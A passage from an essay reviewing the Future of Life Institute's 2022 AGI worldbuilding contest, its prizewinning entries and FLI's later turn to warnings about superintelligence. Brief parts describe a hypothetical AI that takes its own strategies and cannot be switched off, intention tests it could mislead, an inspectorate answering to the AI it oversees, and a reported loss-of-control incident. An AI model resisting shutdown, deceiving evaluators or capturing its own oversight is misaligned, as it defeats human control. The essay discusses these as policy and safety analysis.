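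Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the opposite method to FLI's for their own forecast, *AI 2027* (2025). They started from the present and repeatedly asked what was likely to happen next, without choosing the ending first. This avoids the pressure to set variables to easy values, but the forecast can still be wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR reported was several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research.

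The new evidence is more about when AGI will arrive than about how fast things will move afterwards. That is still a problem for FLI's rules, because they set the year of the imagined world, 2045, as well as the minimum time since AGI arrived. Shah's shortest schedule allows a little over six years between AGI and the singularity, which is enough if AGI arrives in 2040. If it arrives in 2030, the world has to stay recognisable for fifteen years. A slow takeoff of the kind Shah described would probably not last that long by itself, so an entrant writing today would need to imagine people deliberately holding AI back. Tadepalli's argument suggests that if much of the acceleration depends on computing power for research, governments could gain some control over the speed of takeoff by restricting that computing power.

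## What the entries imagined and what followed

The contest drew about 500 registrations, as The Millennium Project reported on the day of the results, and 144 teams finished an entry. The Future of Life Institute counted 352 people from 44 countries in those teams. Most registrations did not lead to a finished entry, which is unsurprising given how much FLI asked for. Even one of the prizewinning teams finished its timeline only the day before the deadline.

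Eight of the 20 finalists won first, second or third prizes. FLI later interviewed their makers for a podcast series, *Imagine A World* (2023), whose episode notes give the ranking.

| Prize | World | Makers | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | To Light | Mako Yass, Auckland | A life-extending drug and an equal share of resources for everyone |
| Second | Core Central | Seven researchers, mostly at Cambridge | One AGI system administers the world |
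| Second | Crossing Points | Five people, mostly academics in Bristol and Edinburgh | How technology affects people its designers overlooked |
| Second | Peace Through Prophecy | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich, Holly Oatley | Better collective decisions make safe AGI possible |
| Third | AI for the People | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White, J.R. Harris | Randomly chosen lawmakers, and conversation with animals |
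| Third | Computing Counsel | A team of three | AI advisers, and a war between advertisers and ad filters |
| Third | Digital Nations | Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley, Tracey Kamande, Kenya | Countries without territory, and AGIs raised like children |
| Third | Hall of Mirrors | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin, Bryce Hidysmith | Ordinary AI splits society into separate realities |

FLI had planned two second prizes and five thirds, so it apparently moved one entry up. The Millennium Project was in the fourth-place group.

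The bonus for larger teams had mixed results. The eight winning teams averaged 3.5 members, compared with about 2.4 across all entries. But only two of them had the five members needed to double their prize, and a lone author won first place.

### "To Light"

Mako Yass, who has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, entered because people kept calling the rules impossible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about his world, he told the host, Guillaume Riesen, that the critics had a really good point, "but there were holes in it".

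His 2045 is one of the least familiar in the contest. An AI has designed Brightmoss, a medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and dove-shaped drones deliver it in free sachets. Brightmoss stays in the body and is alive, because Yass thinks any single medicine that did so much would have to be. Another process, tempering, moves a person's mind into a stronger, more flexible form with greater intelligence and no natural death. Yass admits he has no concrete idea how this would work. Some people leave Earth to live in huge structures around the sun. The judges gave this world first prize, so they evidently did not think the ground rules required a 2045 much like the present.

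Some people refuse all of it and live in simpler communities closer to nature. They call Brightmoss "Apophis" and tell a story that it comes from a flesh-eating fungus. In a comment under Wagner's post about the finalists, Yass explained that the story came partly from early analyses by civilians, since debunked, after someone first distributed the drug illegally.

These characters are a good reply to Czynski, who had argued that a truly good future would frighten people today. Yass accepts that it would and writes the frightened people into the story. He says that a good future must leave room for them, and in his world nobody forces them to change. But he also thinks that each death among them is a tragedy, and that persuading them is the main problem left once people have solved alignment. He even chose the name Brightmoss to make the drug less alarming. If the persuaders have augmented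 minds and their listeners do not, it is hard to tell persuasion from pressure.

Wealth in "To Light" is almost perfectly even because every human receives an equal share of the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. Yass does not claim to know how the division would work. He hopes that if everyone starts with an equal share and has the best possible financial advice, wealth will stay roughly equal without further redistribution, though he says this is unclear. I doubt advice would be enough, since two people with the same adviser can still differ in luck and in how much they want to spend now.

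The part closest to policy concerns the years before AGI. Yass assumed that if companies keep training more powerful systems, one system will quite abruptly begin to set its own strategies and act on them. By then, on this assumption, people will be unable to switch it off and will not get a second try. Riesen was not convinced that these properties had to come together, and asked whether a system could be very intelligent and still stay where its makers put it. Yass replied that this would be a good outcome, because people could use such a system to help build one they knew was safe.

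In case they are not so lucky, he proposes radical transparency. Before releasing a system, researchers would test its intentions and its predictions about what will happen after release, and publish the results. Riesen gives the example of a team reporting that a new AI predicts human extinction within 50 years of its public release. Yass hopes that the shock would lead countries to form a global alliance, in which the best thinkers work together in highly secure virtual spaces to build a safe AGI.

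Such a test could be misled, so a reassuring result would not show that a system was safe. But Yass's plan depends mainly on an alarming result and how governments respond to it. Real incidents now provide a little evidence about how people respond to alarm. The Future of Life Institute's August 2026 newsletter, headed "The most urgent warning shot yet", covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for an option to slow down. Alarm can clearly prompt people inside the industry to act, but the plan needs rival governments to form an alliance quickly, which is a much bigger step.

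### Who controls AGI

"Core Central", an entry by a Cambridge team, puts a single system in charge. In CSER's summary, the largest supercomputer ever built sits underground in Antarctica and directs continental and regional "Cores", which run much of the world's administration. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so friendly "Avatars" act as go-betweens and also work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. A new UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, checks that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures.

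This agency looks like the weak point because an AI system founded it and some of its officers are Avatars, who take instructions from the Cores. Part of the inspectorate therefore answers to the system it inspects. The team gave more credit to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. A real government could copy that increase, although money would not guarantee a solution. In its earlier notice about the final, CSER (2022) quoted the team as saying its world "isn't perfect".

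The ground rules also left "Core Central" little room. Its AGI is exactly five years old in 2045, the minimum FLI allowed. The system is already moving the world beyond nation states, which is hard to reconcile with the steady balance between the US, the EU and China that the rules required.

"Digital Nations" has more than 1,000 AGIs. The Kenyan team imagined developers copying the human brain's structure and raising each "digital person" in a nursery, with constant, kind attention from humans. The team said in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* that such AGIs would have a human-like capacity for moral knowledge. With a thousand of them, one AGI with a bad character would matter less than a fault in Core Central. But many humans with loving parents turn out badly, and the team's case depends on digital persons resembling humans in the relevant ways.

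Rebecca Rapple, a finalist from Portland, Oregon, imagined an AGI called TAI that connects to nearly every human brain and is not directly under human control. TAI has declared that "she loves every soul", and people trust her. FLI had asked how AGI stayed safe and under control. Rapple's answer addresses only safety, and it relies on TAI's own declaration.

Vassar's team took the opposite approach in "Hall of Mirrors", where people develop AGI but keep it from having much practical effect, while narrower AI remakes the world. This answers the complaint that AGI would leave nothing recognisable. But in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar called it "extremely contrived" that AGI could arrive even as fast as it does in the story and people could still be cautious enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of surviving. His best guess was that humanity survives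 because AGI comes much more slowly.

In the argument over the rules, Wagner had defended telling hopeful stories about an outcome with a 30% chance, but said he would worry about misleading readers if the chance were 0.001%. Vassar's estimate for a world like the one in his prizewinning entry is much closer to 0.001%.

### Institutions and wealth

In "Peace Through Prophecy", by Wagner's team, better institutions lead to safe AGI. Governments adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, where citizens can vote directly or lend their votes to someone they trust. Countries copy these reforms because they want to grow as fast as their rivals, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. The reforms produce a more capable civilisation, which recognises the danger of misaligned AI and agrees on an international plan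 for building superintelligence safely.

This world probably offers governments more to try than any other winning entry, since a ministry could set up a prediction market without waiting for anything else in the story. But political reforms spread over decades, and if AGI arrives around 2030, Wagner's countries would have to build it before the reforms had made most of them wiser.

"AI for the People" relies on sortition, choosing lawmakers by lot much as courts choose jurors. White had co-created the Occupy Wall Street movement, and the team wanted to return power to individuals. People in this world can also earn money by selling their personal data. In the most dramatic change, an AI breakthrough lets humans communicate with other animals, and humans have to rethink their place among them.

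In the Kenyan team's entry, Tonga becomes the first country without territory. Rising seas force most Tongans abroad, and the UN recognises their state in digital form, with passports and a currency but no need for land. Other communities then seek the same status, and people can belong to several at once. Less than a year after FLI announced the winners, the nearby island state of Tuvalu revealed plans to become the world's first digital nation. Whitaker said in FLI's *Imagine A World* episode on "Digital Nations" that the team had not heard of any such plan when it entered. Riesen called the story of Tonga "incredibly prescient". It was a good guess about climate change and statehood, but it isn't evidence of how well the team foresaw AGI.

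The worlds differ most over wealth. Rapple invented a currency called Contribucks, which people earn by helping others and which loses value the longer they keep it. In "Computing Counsel", corporations attack one another by redistributing their competitors' wealth to their own customers. Inequality persists in "Hall of Mirrors", and in "Digital Nations" it hardly declines until digital persons suggest new ways to tackle it. Riesen told Yass that many of the worlds FLI received used some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Yass's equal shares are much more radical, because basic income leaves existing fortunes intact unless heavy taxes fund it.

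### What readers noticed

Wagner found many of the entries surprisingly gloomy about corporations and the climate, yet unaware of how hard alignment is. Among the prizewinners, "Computing Counsel" has plenty of corporate misbehaviour and "Digital Nations" has a drowned country, but Yass, Wagner and the Cambridge team all treat alignment as a problem that could have ended in disaster. Perhaps the judges favoured entrants who knew about alignment.

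The judges' taste was close to Wagner's. Before the results came out, his post for the Effective Altruism Forum recommended four worlds and described two more. All six, including his own, placed in the top eight, which would happen about once in 1,400 tries if six finalists were picked at random. A reader congratulated him on predicting the results "impressively well". His post may also have brought those worlds extra public comments.

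The Cambridge team included existential risk researchers, and Vassar had been president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. That is a little disappointing for a contest meant to reach beyond FLI's usual circle. But the winners also included a Nairobi science educator, an Occupy organiser and a researcher on accessible technology for the elderly, and FLI would probably not have met them at an AI conference.

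All of these patterns are impressions. The entrants chose to take part, reviewers and judges picked the 20 worlds that most people read, and nobody appears to have published a systematic analysis of all 144 entries. Riesen gave no count with the remark about basic income, so it could mean 30 worlds or 100.

### From hopeful worlds to warnings

In the newsletter that announced the winners, Jones also advertised the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which the organisation Hollywood, Health and Society ran with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East. Writers had to submit the pilot of a television series set in a good future and explain along the way how people had reached it. Jones called the scriptwriting contest "very much a follow-up initiative".

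*Imagine A World* came out between 5 September and 17 October 2023, with one episode of about an hour for each of the eight winners. The series gave the winners far more room than the contest had, and Riesen pressed them on details, as he did with Yass on AI agency. FLI said in every episode's notes that it did not endorse the ideas. That fits Yelizarova's promise not to push any particular future, but it also meant that FLI had not yet chosen any of the entries' ideas to argue for.

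Of the contest's goals, shaping policy has the least evidence of success. Yelizarova had told *IEEE Spectrum* that if entrants suggested new institutions, "those can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". FLI does not appear to have traced any policy, grant or project to an entry since. The entries may still have had an effect, because an idea can influence people without anyone recording where it came from. But FLI had been quick to credit its 2019 summit with policy initiatives, and would have had good reason to do the same for the contest.

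Meanwhile, FLI's own message was changing. In 2024 it ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest on the risks of superintelligence, and warned entrants that once people build AI that surpasses them at everything, they should expect "to lose control by default". The contest received more than 180 submissions, compared with 144 in 2022, though a single video or poster series takes much less work than a worldbuild. The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a short film in which television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season.

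FLI was now paying for depictions of what could go wrong, the kind of storytelling Yelizarova had complained about two years earlier. FLI had also worried then that vivid disasters could turn people against a technology altogether. The film Shepherd is more careful than the average killer-robot story, because its writers argue about how and why an AI would become dangerous. Still, at least one judge missed the older approach and praised a runner-up for being "not all doomy".

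Aguirre went further in his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, arguing that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence, at least for now, because nobody knows how to control systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to limit the computing power that companies can use to train and run AI, and developers to make powerful tools that people can direct. The essay got a creative contest of its own, with more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that would spread its ideas and motivate people to act.

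A worldbuild that followed this advice would have broken the contest's ground rule about AGI, although FLI had only asked entrants to suppose that AGI exists and had not said that anyone should build it. In 2022 Aguirre wanted to know what a good world with AGI would look like, but by 2025 he thought that a good future depended on stopping short of it. Among the winners, "Hall of Mirrors" is closest to his new position because it relies mostly on narrower AI, and "Core Central" is probably the furthest from it. FLI's contest page now links to Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

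FLI still runs a programme called Futures, whose 2026 projects include a Pro-Human Assembly. It also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These endorsers are a broader group than the contest attracted, but the declaration they agreed on is much less detailed than a worldbuild.
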